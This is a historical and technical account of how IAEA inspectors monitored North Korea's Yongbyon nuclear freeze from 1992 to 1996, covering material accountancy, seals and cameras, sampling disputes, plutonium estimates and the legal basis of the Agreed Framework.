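# Monitoring North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear freeze, 1994 to 2002

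## The Yongbyon site and the tools used to watch it

From November 1994 to December 2002 North Korea kept five nuclear facilities shut while inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) watched them. The IAEA, a UN-related body in Vienna, verifies that states do not use nuclear material for weapons. The five were a small working reactor, the plant that made its fuel, the plant that extracted plutonium from the used fuel, and two larger reactors still under construction. North Korea had agreed to this halt, usually called the freeze, in the Agreed Framework of October 1994, in which the United States promised it fuel oil and two modern power reactors. In December 2002 North Korea removed the IAEA's seals, interfered with its cameras and expelled the inspectors, who left on the 31st.

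Four of the five facilities are at Yongbyon, which the IAEA spells Nyongbyon, about 60 miles north of Pyongyang. The largest, an unfinished reactor, is about 20 kilometres away at Taechon. Together, the five facilities covered nearly every step from uranium metal to bomb plutonium, and the order of those steps determined what the inspectors had to watch.

### The plutonium route

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, with about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. In a reactor, the uranium-235 atoms split and give off neutrons. Some of the uranium-238 absorbs these neutrons and then decays into plutonium-239, the plutonium isotope best suited to weapons. Because plutonium is a different element, a chemical plant can separate it from the uranium. A state can also make material for a bomb by enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 and needs no reactor, but the frozen facilities did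 not enrich uranium.

The route starts at the fuel fabrication plant, which turned natural uranium into metal rods and fitted each with a magnesium-alloy sleeve. *North Korean Nuclear Facilities After the Agreed Framework* (Braun, Hecker and colleagues, 2016), which draws on seven years of visits by a Stanford University delegation, reports that North Korea refuelled the small reactor in 2003 and again in 2005 with rods made before the freeze. After both loadings, a warehouse still held about 1,700 finished rods and 12,000 bare ones meant for the next larger reactor. A full core of the small reactor takes 8,000 rods, so close to 30,000 rods, finished or half-finished, must have been in storage when the plant closed. Closing the plant therefore did little to cut off the reactor's fuel supply, and the stored rods needed monitoring as much as the machines did.

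The small reactor began operating in 1986. Engineers call it the 5 MWe reactor, after its planned electrical output of 5 megawatts. Graphite slows the neutrons enough for natural uranium to sustain a chain reaction, and carbon dioxide gas carries off the heat, as in the larger British reactors at Calder Hall. When the Stanford visitors were in its control room in January 2004, it was running at its full thermal power of 25 megawatts but generating only 2.2 megawatts of electricity. It can make at most about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year.

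The plutonium from Yongbyon's reactor is also suited to weapons. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more plutonium builds up in it, but the share of plutonium-239 falls as other isotopes accumulate, and those make a bomb harder to design and handle. Braun and colleagues cite an estimate that the fuel removed from the reactor in 1994 had produced 700 megawatt-days of heat per ton. *Verifying the Agreed Framework* (May, Braun and colleagues, 2001) uses a typical figure of 45,000 megawatt-days per ton for light-water reactors, the type the United States had promised North Korea, and puts the plutonium-239 share at about 57 per cent. The share at Yongbyon is above 93 per cent.

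Operators normally replace the whole core after about three years and leave the spent rods to cool for several months in a pond next to the reactor. The pond is poorly suited to long-term storage because the magnesium alloy corrodes in water. The site's director told the Stanford visitors that lightly used fuel could sit there safely for up to five years. Braun and colleagues add that this would require very precise control of the water's acidity, which Yongbyon had not achieved in 1994. The risk of corrosion creates pressure to reprocess the fuel, whatever the owner's intentions.

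Reprocessing takes place across the river, about a quarter of a mile from the pond, in a plant that North Korea calls the Radiochemical Laboratory. Workers there dissolve the rods, and machines called mixer-settlers separate the plutonium from the uranium and the radioactive waste. *Getting Back to Go* (Wolfsthal 2003), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment's non-proliferation project, gives the plant's capacity in 1994 as 220 to 250 tons of spent fuel a year. The small reactor's core weighs about 50 tons, so the plant could in theory process a core in ten to twelve weeks and stand idle for most of the next three years. North Korea evidently built it to handle more fuel than that reactor produced.

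North Korea intended to follow the 50 MWe reactor at Yongbyon with a 200 MWe reactor at Taechon. By Wolfsthal's figures, the 5, 50 and 200 MWe reactors would make 6, 56 and 220 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for 1, 11 and 44 weapons at roughly 5 kilograms each. The two larger reactors, which were not yet running, accounted for about 98 per cent of that output. The total of more than 50 weapons a year overstates how much plutonium North Korea could have separated, because Wolfsthal also rates the reprocessing plant as big enough for the fuel of the 5 and 50 MWe reactors only. The 220 kilograms from Taechon would have stayed in the spent fuel until North Korea built more reprocessing capacity.

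It is also unclear how soon the two larger reactors would have started. The site's director said the 50 MWe reactor was within a year of completion when work stopped, while Wolfsthal thought both were years away. Either way, most of what the freeze held back depended on these two construction sites, which were easy to monitor. The small reactor, its spent fuel and the reprocessing plant were harder to monitor.

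### How inspectors keep track of material

The IAEA measures nuclear material, then relies on seals and cameras to show that the measurement still holds. During inspections, its staff check the state's records against what they find, replace the seals and review the recordings.

Measurement comes first. Material accountancy works like a bank statement. For a given area, inspectors take the stock at the start of a period (PB), add what came in (X), subtract what went out (Y), and compare the result with the stock at the end (PE). The IAEA, in the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary, writes the difference as

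MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

where MUF stands for material unaccounted for. In a reactor or a pond the stock consists of separate items, and inspectors can count rods. In a reprocessing plant the rods become liquid and every term carries a measurement error, so a small gap appears even when nobody has taken anything. The inspectors have to judge whether error alone can explain it.

Inspectors need to know how big a gap would matter. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms, which allows for losses in manufacture. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1 per cent in a plutonium reprocessing balance. If the Radiochemical Laboratory had run openly and separated the 62 kilograms a year expected from the 5 and 50 MWe reactors, that uncertainty would have been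 roughly 0.6 kilograms, and a missing 8 kilograms would have stood out at thirteen times the expected error. With Taechon's output added, the error would have grown to nearly 3 kilograms, making the same loss much easier to mistake for measurement error. The expected uncertainty for waste is much higher, at 25 per cent.

A bomb may need less than the 8 kilograms of plutonium that the IAEA uses as its measure. At Wolfsthal's figure of 5 kilograms per weapon, the small reactor makes enough for one bomb a year, compared with three quarters of a bomb by the IAEA's measure.

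The sum also needs a trustworthy starting figure. When a state first comes under inspection, the first PB is whatever the state declares. Inspectors have no earlier balance to compare it with, so they have to test it by other means.

Measuring nuclear material is slow and interrupts work, so the IAEA uses containment and surveillance to avoid repeating it at every visit. Containment means the walls, lids and seals that keep anyone from reaching an item without leaving a trace. Surveillance means watching by camera, by sensor or in person. Both normally support accountancy, but during the freeze, seals on equipment and installations became the main method, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), a report by the audit office of the US Congress. This suited a site where nothing was supposed to move, but it made monitoring depend heavily on small metal seals.

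The standard metal seal is no larger than a coin. *Small device, big effect* (Wagman, IAEA Bulletin, 2022) describes its use. An inspector passes a stranded wire around whatever needs closing, brings the ends together in a copper and brass base, and snaps a cap over them. Months or years later, an inspector checks the wire and the enclosure for damage, cuts the wire and takes the seal back to Vienna.

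Random scratches and smears of solder on the metal inside the cap identify each seal. The IAEA records an image of these marks before use, and staff compare it with the returned seal. The marks would be much harder to forge than a serial number. The seal does not have to be on nuclear material. The IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards* gives the example of a seal on a bolt, which shows that the door or crane the bolt holds in place has not moved.

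Inspectors destroy this kind of seal when they check it, and they get the full result only after it has been taken to Vienna. The IAEA also has fibre-optic seals that inspectors can read on the spot, and electronic ones that log each opening and closing. No seal on a door can show whether someone has cut through the back wall, so inspectors also have to examine the enclosure and the wire.

Cameras cover the places where people and equipment still need to move. In its 2011 handbook of safeguards equipment, the IAEA requires the interval between pictures to be well below the shortest time in which anyone could remove an item. At least two pictures should catch any move, since two are needed to see which way the item went. Suppose a crane takes at least twenty minutes to lift a loaded flask out of a pond and carry it out of view. A camera taking a picture every thirty minutes could miss the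 whole job. A picture every fifteen minutes would catch it once and perhaps twice, but the interval must be ten minutes or less to guarantee two pictures.

Cameras work best in a place like a spent fuel pond, where little happens and any large movement looks unusual. Their record can be inconclusive for mundane reasons, such as the lights going out. Someone also has to review the images, and when the freeze began an inspector had to collect the recording in person, because the IAEA did not begin routinely transmitting such data off-site until 1997.

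All this equipment preserves "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record that an item has not changed since someone last verified it. For example, an inspector watches twenty spent fuel rods go into a steel canister, checks that each is radioactive and weighs what a uranium rod should, writes down the canister's number and seals the lid. If a year later the seal is intact, its markings match and the canister shows no cuts, the inspector can report twenty rods without opening it.

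If the seal wire is broken, the rods may well all be there, and the IAEA notes that an anomaly of this kind does not necessarily mean that anyone has removed material. But the old count no longer proves it, so inspectors have to open the canister and count, weigh and measure the rods again. Even that may not be enough, because twenty rods on the recount could be twenty different rods unless the first inspector recorded something individual about each one. Wolfsthal, writing a month after the inspectors left Yongbyon, judged that re-verifying the spent fuel there could take months, if not years, even if every canister turned up unopened.

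### How much warning the tools can give

How often inspectors must return depends on how quickly the material could become a weapon. The IAEA estimates that "conversion time" for each form of material and sets goals for detecting the sudden removal of a significant quantity. Applied to the materials on the Yongbyon route, the figures are:

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
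|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh rods of natural uranium | 10 tons of uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |
| Spent fuel, in the reactor or the pond | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Separated plutonium, as a pure compound | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days | 1 month |

The conversion times assume that the state has already built its workshops and tested every part of the bomb except the nuclear material. On that assumption, the last two rows show that once plutonium is out of the spent fuel, a state could finish the conversion before the IAEA's own deadline for noticing. The useful warning comes earlier, while the plutonium is still in the spent fuel, which is a good reason for a freeze to forbid reprocessing as well as shut down the reactor.

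There was little time to detect reprocessing at Yongbyon. A core that had run for three years at 6 kilograms of plutonium a year would hold 18 kilograms, and the Radiochemical Laboratory, at its nominal rate, would need about five weeks to extract the first 8. Inspectors visiting every three months could miss that entirely. The IAEA kept inspectors in the country continuously, so they could expect to find a broken seal much sooner.

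The equipment can detect interference but cannot prevent it. Anyone with wire cutters can remove a metal seal, and the IAEA says in its handbook that its seals give no physical protection and that it did not design them to. Cameras cannot physically stop anyone either. A state that removes the seals in full view of the inspectors has not defeated the equipment, because the equipment still reveals the removal. The IAEA expects the risk of early detection to deter states from trying, but it describes that effect as essentially impossible to quantify.

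## 1992 to October 1994: an unverified declaration and a lost reactor record

Seals and cameras only preserve what inspectors have already checked, and the IAEA could not verify North Korea's initial declaration of its plutonium. Its inspectors began work there in May 1992 and within months had evidence that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When the freeze began in November 1994, they still did not know whether the difference was a few grams or several kilograms.

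North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in December 1985. The treaty requires states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them, and to bring into force within 18 months a safeguards agreement that lets the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. North Korea's agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, nearly five years late. On 4 May it submitted its initial declaration, a report of all its nuclear material. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer 1997) reports that before the declaration, the IAEA had officially known only of a small Soviet-supplied research reactor and a test assembly. The declaration added the 5 MWe reactor, its fuel plant, the Radiochemical Laboratory and the two larger reactors. Inspectors had to establish whether it was correct (accurate in what it listed) and complete (leaving nothing out).

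### What the samples showed

North Korea declared very little plutonium, which it said came from damaged rods taken out of the 5 MWe reactor and reprocessed in a single run in the spring of 1990. The rods reportedly held about 130 grams of plutonium, of which the plant recovered about 90 and lost the other 40 to waste and equipment. A 30 per cent loss is high but possible in a new plant. The 90 grams recovered is about a ninetieth of the IAEA's significant quantity. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright 1994) puts the number of rods needed to supply the 130 grams at only about 70, out of a core of nearly 8,000.

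To check this account, the inspectors took samples of the declared plutonium and the liquid waste, and wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers purify plutonium and turn it into oxide. Laboratories in Austria, elsewhere in Europe and in the United States analysed the samples, and the results conflicted with the account in three ways.

The first was the date. Reactor plutonium contains a little plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing strips the americium out, so freshly separated plutonium starts with almost none and accumulates it at a known rate. If a sample now holds *x* grams of americium-241 and *y* grams of plutonium-241, the time since separation is

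t = (1/λ) ln((x + y)/y)

where λ, the decay constant, is about 0.048 per year. After one year about 5 per cent of the plutonium-241 has turned into americium, after two years about 9 per cent, and after three about 14. If North Korea had reprocessed only once, every wipe should have given a date in 1990. The IAEA's results pointed to separate runs in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

North Korean workers had cleaned the glove boxes with solvents, which might have removed more of one element than the other and so shifted the apparent dates. But the IAEA found the same kind of inconsistency in wipes from nearby areas where nobody had used solvents.

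The second problem was that the plutonium North Korea presented did not match the waste. Plutonium from one batch of fuel should have the same mix of isotopes wherever it ends up. But the share of plutonium-240 in the waste and the glove boxes differed from the share in the presented plutonium, which implied that other fuel had gone through the plant. In a talk in 2000, Albright and Wolfsthal recalled that the IAEA had compared this to finding one red glove and one yellow glove and wanting to know where the other two were.

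The isotopes also suggested that the fuel had been in the reactor longer, or at higher power, than North Korea claimed. If so, even the declared rods should have yielded more plutonium than North Korea reported.

North Korea responded that waste from a 1975 experiment, in which its scientists separated a few grams of plutonium from research reactor fuel, had mixed with the newer waste. It attributed the irradiation discrepancy to uneven conditions in the reactor core. According to Albright, some US and IAEA officials thought these explanations could account for a few of the inconsistencies but not the glove-box measurements, and North Korea produced few operating records to support them.

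The inspectors could use particles in the samples to date a batch of plutonium, but not to determine its size. This left two possible explanations: North Korea had reprocessed either additional research reactor fuel, which would put the undeclared plutonium at a few tens of grams at most, or additional fuel from the 5 MWe reactor, which could put it at several kilograms.

### The two waste sites

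The waste could show how much fuel North Korea had dissolved. Albright noted that the waste at the laboratory matched the declaration (presumably in amount, since its isotopes did not), so the waste from any further reprocessing had to be somewhere else.

US satellite photographs showed two possible waste sites. One was an outdoor store whose concrete structure, with its pattern of round and square holes, resembled the waste stores that accompany Soviet-supplied research reactors. Later photographs showed it covered with earth and landscaping, while the declared waste site nearby was new and barely used. The other was a building 50 metres long, about 150 metres east of the Radiochemical Laboratory. Early photographs showed two storeys, but earth banked around the lower one left only the upper storey visible in later photographs. Two trenches that could have held pipes ran between the building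 and the laboratory.

Inspectors entered this building once, in September 1992. Their hosts first took them to a coal plant, and let them into the right building only after a weekend's wait. The inspectors had to leave their instruments at a checkpoint, and saw what looked like a one-storey military store. They noticed recently moved earth and the type of floor they would have expected above a hidden basement, but they could not test for a basement and later disagreed about what they had seen.

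On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, formally requested a special inspection of both sites, a procedure that lets the IAEA ask for access to information and places beyond those a state has declared. North Korea refused, saying that these were ordinary military sites and that the IAEA was acting on a hostile country's espionage. Blix later offered arrangements to protect any military secrets, but North Korea still refused.

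The IAEA's Board of Governors backed the request on 25 February. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, which requires three months' notice. On 1 April the Board found the country in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the UN Security Council, which on 11 May called on North Korea to comply. On 11 June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it after talks with the United States.

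### Cameras without inspections

North Korea argued that the suspension gave it a "unique status", partly in the treaty and partly out of it. It said it would allow "continuity of safeguards", meaning upkeep of the IAEA's equipment, and would discuss everything else with the United States. The IAEA replied that a country that had not left the treaty was still bound by its safeguards agreement.

This was the first time that inspectors had to rely mainly on seals and cameras at Yongbyon. Blix described the result in a September 1993 report, which appears in the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993). North Korea had declared seven facilities, but inspectors who visited in May and August could work at only two, the 5 MWe reactor and the Radiochemical Laboratory. Before the August visit, North Korea said that the inspectors could come only to replace tapes and batteries.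 The inspectors also wanted to check all the seals, and they left after completing only part of their work.

Then the visits stopped for nearly seven months. Cameras at the time ran out of tape if nobody changed it. The IAEA secretariat acknowledged in its September 1994 report, *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic*, that surveillance at the Radiochemical Laboratory had failed for certain periods and that inspectors had found seals broken. It could not tell from cameras and seals alone whether the plant had operated at any time between February 1993 and March 1994.

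In December 1993 Blix told the Board that safeguards in North Korea could no longer be said to provide "any meaningful assurance" of peaceful use, even at the declared facilities. This was partly because the equipment was ageing, but also because nobody was counting fresh fuel, auditing the operating records or visiting the other five facilities. A camera in the reactor hall could not show whether the fuel plant across the site was making rods. Blix had told North Korea that autumn that inspection activities were not "a menu to select from", in an exchange that the UN Security Council circulated in October.

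Inspectors returned in March 1994 with an agreed list of tasks, but North Korea blocked several of the tasks at the Radiochemical Laboratory. It refused to let inspectors take wipe samples from the glove boxes. In a letter published by the UN Security Council (1994), it argued that samples of liquid from nearby tanks were enough. The IAEA had put that liquid there to freeze the outflow of nuclear material. North Korea later relented, calling this a special exception. The inspectors then took samples and mapped gamma radiation at selected points to look for signs of recent activity. The first results did not indicate that anyone had reprocessed recently irradiated fuel.

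Reprocessing leaves radioactive traces, which the inspectors could use to make up for some of what the cameras had missed. But during the same visit they were surprised to find a second reprocessing line, nearly identical to the first, at an advanced stage of construction. It would roughly double the plant's capacity, and much of it had been built while the inspectors were shut out.

### The reactor core

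The fuel in the 5 MWe reactor could also have shown what North Korea had done before 1992. North Korea maintained that this was the original core, loaded in 1986, except for damaged rods that had been removed. If so, North Korea could not have separated kilograms of plutonium from this reactor's fuel. But the reactor had shut down for between 70 and 100 days in 1989. Albright estimated, based on British reactors of similar design, that one unloading machine could have replaced one-half to two-thirds of the core in 70 days. The IAEA therefore wanted to know whether the rods in the reactor in 1994 had been there for eight years or five.

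Without trustworthy operating records, the core's average irradiation would not have shown how long the fuel had been in the reactor. Albright calculated that an average of 400 megawatt-days per ton could have come from running the reactor at full power for 25 per cent of the time since 1986 or 45 per cent of the time since 1989.

The pattern across the core would have been much more informative. Rods near the centre absorb several times more neutrons than rods near the edge. A moderately irradiated rod might be an old one from the edge or a newer one from closer to the centre, so its measurement means little unless its position is known. If inspectors had known the positions, they could have compared the measurements with the values expected for each possible history. If North Korea had replaced part of the core, irradiation should have jumped between neighbouring rods. North Korea had also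 told the IAEA that the control rods had suppressed the reaction on one side of the core in the early years. In principle, only the original core would still show some trace of that uneven start.

The IAEA asked to select a few hundred fuel rods from specific positions as they were unloaded, set them apart and secure them for later measurement. It had sent North Korea the details in February 1993. On 12 May 1994 North Korea told the IAEA that unloading had already begun, and some of the core was out before inspectors arrived. Talks in Pyongyang from 25 to 27 May failed. By then almost half the fuel was out, and Blix reported that the pattern of removal had already prevented the full range of measures. The operators were using a second machine and working around the clock. On 2 June the IAEA declared that the opportunity to select and secure rods for later measurement had been lost. By mid-June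 the core was nearly empty.

North Korea denied that it had destroyed anything. The IAEA's *Communications Dated 27 and 28 May 1994 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1994) includes North Korea's description of its method for tracing the rods. It said the machine emptied four channels at a time into one basket of 40 rods, and operators recorded the channels and where each basket went in the pond. Each rod's original position could later be worked out by measuring the gamma radiation at both ends of the rod and calculating how the neutrons had been distributed along the channels. North Korea said that experiments had proved the method.

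The IAEA rejected this proposal for two reasons, which North Korea quoted in its reply. The measurements would rest on operators' records that nobody could verify, and the arrangement of the rods would be impossible to reconstruct. The proposal was also circular, because the IAEA needed the rods' positions to interpret the radiation, while North Korea would have inferred the positions from the radiation and a calculated pattern. That could have hidden the kind of irregularity the inspectors were looking for.

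North Korea also argued, on legal grounds, that selecting rods was a check on its initial declaration, while its unique status obliged it only to preserve continuity. It complained that in early 1993 it had offered to let the rods be used to settle the inconsistencies, but the IAEA had insisted on the special inspection instead.

The IAEA kept track of the fuel fairly well during the unloading. Cameras covered the reactor hall and the pond building, an instrument in the transfer channel counted the rods, and the agency was reasonably confident that nobody had diverted the discharged fuel. But a seal placed on a basket in June 1994 could show only that the same 40 rods stayed in it from then on. It could not show where the rods had been in the core, because that information was already lost when the inspector closed the seal. Blix called the loss irreversible.

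The IAEA Board suspended most technical aid to North Korea on 10 June, and North Korea left the agency three days later. With the United States seeking sanctions, former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang and obtained an offer to halt the programme while talks continued. Inspectors stayed, but through the summer North Korea confined them mainly to replacing seals and servicing cameras at the reactor and the laboratory. Some restrictions were still in place when the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October. The agreement postponed the question of past plutonium for years.

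### How much plutonium North Korea already had

Every estimate in kilograms depends on the 1989 shutdown, because the samples could not supply a quantity.

| Who held the estimate | Plutonium separated before the freeze |
|---|---|
| North Korea | about 0.09 kg |
| US State Department | 6–8 kg |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency | 8–9 kg |
| Albright, as an upper range | 6–13 kg |

The US government figures come from NRDC's *North Korea's Nuclear Program*, which also reports much higher estimates by South Korean, Japanese and Russian analysts. The intelligence agencies believed that North Korea had removed the whole core in 1989. A 1994 paper in the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) archive describes the evidence for this as circumstantial.

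Estimates like Albright's depend heavily on assumptions. The isotopes in the IAEA's samples implied that the fuel had yielded roughly 0.27 to 0.30 kilograms of plutonium per ton. A full 50-ton core would then hold about 14 kilograms, and half a core about 7. Allowing for a 10 per cent loss in reprocessing gives a range of 6 to 13 kilograms. But the sampled fuel may have been more heavily irradiated than the rest, in which case the whole core might have held only about 10 kilograms. Albright also warned that the published estimates might be high, because no analyst wants to underestimate a bomb programme.

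The CIA concluded that North Korea had enough plutonium for one or perhaps two weapons. The Nautilus Institute's *The North Korean Plutonium Stock Mid-2005* gives two reasons to prefer the lower number: a first effort might well lose 20 per cent of the plutonium, and each weapon would need 4 to 5 kilograms.

It is still unclear whether the reactor's first core came out in 1989 or stayed in until 1994. In *Verifying North Korea's Plutonium Production with Nuclear Archaeology*, de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt (2021) estimated North Korea's 2020 plutonium stock at about 46 kilograms in the first case and about 40 in the second, with an uncertainty of 8 kilograms or more on each figure. They proposed measuring trace isotopes in the reactor's graphite, which show its total neutron exposure regardless of how often the fuel has been changed.

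The reprocessing waste could also still help establish how many cores the reactor had discharged. Jung, Bosse and Göttsche (2025), in *Reconstructing North Korea's Plutonium Production History with Bayesian Inference-Based Reprocessing Waste Analysis*, simulated a tank containing waste from every core discharged up to 2018, which would be five by North Korea's account or six if there was an extra one in 1989. Their method identified the correct history in both cases, but they had no real samples and assumed that all the waste went into one tank. If North Korea piped the waste from a 1989 core into the building east of the laboratory, a sample from the main tank would miss it.

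## November 1994 to 1996: how the freeze was defined and monitored

Kang Sok Ju of North Korea and the American negotiator Robert Gallucci signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994. The four-page text, reproduced in the IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994), is mostly about energy and diplomacy. Under it, the United States would arrange for light-water reactors with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts by a target date of 2003. Until the first was finished, it would arrange deliveries of heavy oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year. North Korea would freeze its graphite-moderated reactors and "related facilities", and would finish dismantling them when the new reactors were complete.

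The Agreed Framework contains only a few lines on monitoring. North Korea had one month, until 21 November, to fully implement the freeze. During that month and for as long as the freeze lasted, it would let the IAEA monitor the frozen facilities and would provide "full cooperation", which the agreement does not define. The United States and North Korea would find a way to store the spent fuel safely and to dispose of it without reprocessing in North Korea. Ordinary inspections would resume at nuclear facilities outside the freeze once North Korea had a supply contract for the new reactors.

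Full verification was to be the last step, with North Korea letting the IAEA check the accuracy and completeness of its initial declaration when "a significant portion" of the reactor project was complete, but before the key nuclear components arrived. North Korea and the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), the consortium that the United States had set up to build the reactors, defined that phrase in their supply contract of December 1995. According to GAO's summary of the contract, this point would come when the first reactor's containment, turbine and auxiliary buildings were up but its major systems were not yet inside.

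American officials first expected the project to reach this milestone in about 1999. By 2003 the schedule pointed to mid-2005, according to Moon (2003), *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program*, a paper by a South Korean diplomat for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Moon also reports that the project's main contractor, the Korea Electric Power Company, calculated that only two to three months separated the installation of the turbine generator from the delivery of the key components. The IAEA thought it would need three to four years to verify the declaration. If North Korea didn't let inspectors begin until the milestone, construction would have to stop for years while they worked. The IAEA therefore pressed for an early start, but North Korea treated the milestone as the earliest date on which it had any obligation.

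Clinton administration officials told GAO that they accepted the delay because North Korea would not move on the point. They thought North Korea wanted to keep the question of its past plutonium open as leverage, to make sure the United States kept its side of the agreement. Critics objected that the agreement rewarded a country for breaking its treaty obligations and let it renegotiate them. The officials replied that the freeze went well beyond the NPT, which allows a member to separate and stockpile plutonium as long as the IAEA can inspect it. They also argued that if North Korea backed out early, it would gain only some fuel oil, some help with storing its spent fuel, and the "empty shells" of two reactors.

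### From a bilateral agreement to an IAEA mandate

The United States and North Korea had given the IAEA the job of monitoring the freeze, but the IAEA had not signed the Agreed Framework and had no formal instruction to do the work. Blix briefed the IAEA's member states on 25 October and the members of the UN Security Council three days later. He told the member states that a bilateral agreement could not replace or detract from North Korea's safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

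The Security Council responded on 4 November with a statement by its president, extracts of which the IAEA has published. The Council asked the IAEA to take all the steps it thought necessary to monitor the freeze, and to report back. It called the freeze a voluntary measure that went beyond what the NPT and the safeguards agreement required. It also noted that monitoring such a measure fell within the scope of verification under the safeguards agreement, which remained "binding and in force". At a special meeting on 11 November, the IAEA's Board of Governors authorised Blix to carry out the requests.

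The published text of the Agreed Framework does not list the facilities it covers. Blix named the five in his 8 November report to the Board. He also set out what the IAEA understood by a freeze, which the IAEA repeated in its August 1995 report to its General Conference. Under this definition, North Korea would not operate any of the five facilities, and would do no construction work there or at new, related facilities. It would store the spent fuel and dispose of it without reprocessing it in North Korea. If it needed to move nuclear material or equipment within the facilities, carry out maintenance, or transfer nuclear material out, it would do so under observation by inspectors or under some other arrangement with the IAEA.

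US officials told GAO that North Korea accepted this understanding. The IAEA also applied it to equipment that North Korea had already made for the two unfinished reactors, such as the graphite blocks for their cores.

Under the IAEA's definition of the freeze, moving equipment with no inspector present and no prior arrangement was a breach, whatever the purpose. This rule suited the seals and cameras, which could show that something had moved but not why. If the freeze had banned only "operations", each broken seal could have led to an argument over whether the operators had been making plutonium or doing maintenance.

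Maintenance was still a large exception to the freeze, which stopped production but let North Korea keep the means of resuming it. In the spring of 1995 North Korea did maintenance work at the 5 MWe reactor with inspectors present, and said it planned to do the same at the Radiochemical Laboratory, its reprocessing plant. In January 1996 it confirmed it would give notice of such work in advance. The Carnegie Endowment and Nautilus Institute's *Verifying North Korean Nuclear Disarmament* (2003) states that no maintenance took place at the reprocessing plant during the freeze, but this conflicts with GAO's account that operators ran the plant's mixer-settlers briefly every month. North Korea told the IAEA it needed them in working order in case the Agreed Framework collapsed.

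### The dispute over the legal basis

The IAEA and North Korea agreed on most of what the inspectors would do, but not on the legal basis for it. The IAEA held that the 1992 safeguards agreement had never lapsed and already allowed inspectors to monitor the freeze. In its view, only the duty to report to the Security Council was new. North Korea held that it had accepted monitoring only under the Agreed Framework. It said that until it fully complied with the safeguards agreement, the IAEA could carry out ordinary inspections only at facilities outside the freeze.

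The IAEA had the stronger legal case. North Korea owed its safeguards obligations to the IAEA, and it is hard to see how the United States could have released it from them. The Security Council had also sided with the IAEA. But the IAEA was not a party to the 1994 agreement, and the text that Gallucci signed gave some support to North Korea's reading. It provided for ordinary inspections to resume "with respect to the facilities not subject to the freeze" and put full compliance years away. Writing in 2020 about a possible future agreement, the safeguards specialist John Carlson warned that the terms of such agreements determine the IAEA's mandate, which can be "as wide or as limited as the parties agree".

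The dispute determined what inspectors could do from day to day. The safeguards agreement would have entitled them to measure the material at the frozen facilities, whereas confirming a halt required little more than seals and cameras. When an IAEA team visited in January 1995, North Korea accepted seals and cameras but declined several kinds of measurement, including measurement of the plutonium in the spent fuel, saying these belonged to the later stage of full compliance. In June 1996 it was still not providing accounting reports on the frozen facilities.

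North Korea let inspectors measure nuclear material at the facilities outside the freeze and supplied reports on it. These facilities were a small research reactor, two test assemblies, a store for fuel rods and about 30 places with small quantities of nuclear material. At the five frozen facilities, which mattered most for a weapons programme, North Korea did not allow full measurements or supply complete reports.

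North Korea also tied its cooperation to progress in its dealings with the United States. In April 1995 the IAEA invited a North Korean team to Vienna for technical talks, and North Korea proposed Pyongyang in early May instead. On 2 May it said there was little point in talking while its negotiations with the United States over the reactors were stalled. The talks took place in September, after those negotiations had moved forward again. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon throughout, but improvements to the monitoring depended on negotiations in which the IAEA had no part. If the monitoring rested on the Agreed Framework alone, it could also end with the Framework, as it did in December 2002.

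### The monitoring at each facility

Inspectors had been at Yongbyon continuously since May 1994, when North Korea was unloading the reactor. A technical team joined them from 23 to 28 November, arriving two days after the deadline for the freeze. The team visited all the facilities subject to the freeze at Yongbyon and the reactor at Taechon, and the IAEA reports that it "confirmed that they were not in operation and that construction work had stopped". The IAEA and North Korea then identified the critical buildings at each site where the IAEA would apply its measures.

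In December 1994 Blix told the Board that the arrangements would let the IAEA meet most of its objectives. In March 1995 he reported that verification at the frozen facilities was proceeding as the IAEA had envisaged, apart from certain measurements.

The 5 MWe reactor was the simplest of the three completed facilities to monitor, because it was empty and the freeze did not allow North Korea to refuel it. Loading a new core, even at the hurried pace of the 1994 unloading, would have broken seals on the equipment and appeared in weeks of recordings. Inspectors had to watch the neighbouring pond more closely, because it held the fuel that contained the plutonium. From April 1996 they also watched American and North Korean teams move the rods into sealed canisters.

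Inspectors lost access to the fuel fabrication plant during the dispute of 1993 and regained it in September 1994. During the freeze they visited it regularly and monitored it with seals, cameras and inspections, as they did elsewhere. They also had to keep track of the fuel rods North Korea had already made, and in September 1994 they checked the stock of fresh rods in the reactor's own fuel store. The separate fuel rod storage facility was not part of the freeze but was under ordinary safeguards. Inspectors visited it more often than the other facilities outside the freeze because of its importance to the nuclear programme. In 2000, with the fabrication plant closed, North Korea accepted IAEA proposals for repackaging the plant's slag and ash, which still contained uranium, for long-term storage.

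Inspectors had the most difficulty at the Radiochemical Laboratory. As at the other two completed facilities, they relied mainly on seals, which they checked frequently. Video cameras covered areas where a seal was not enough. But North Korea did not let the IAEA seal everything. Its operators wanted access to the mixer-settlers, for example, so the IAEA left that area unsealed and relied on inspections with about 20 minutes to an hour of notice.

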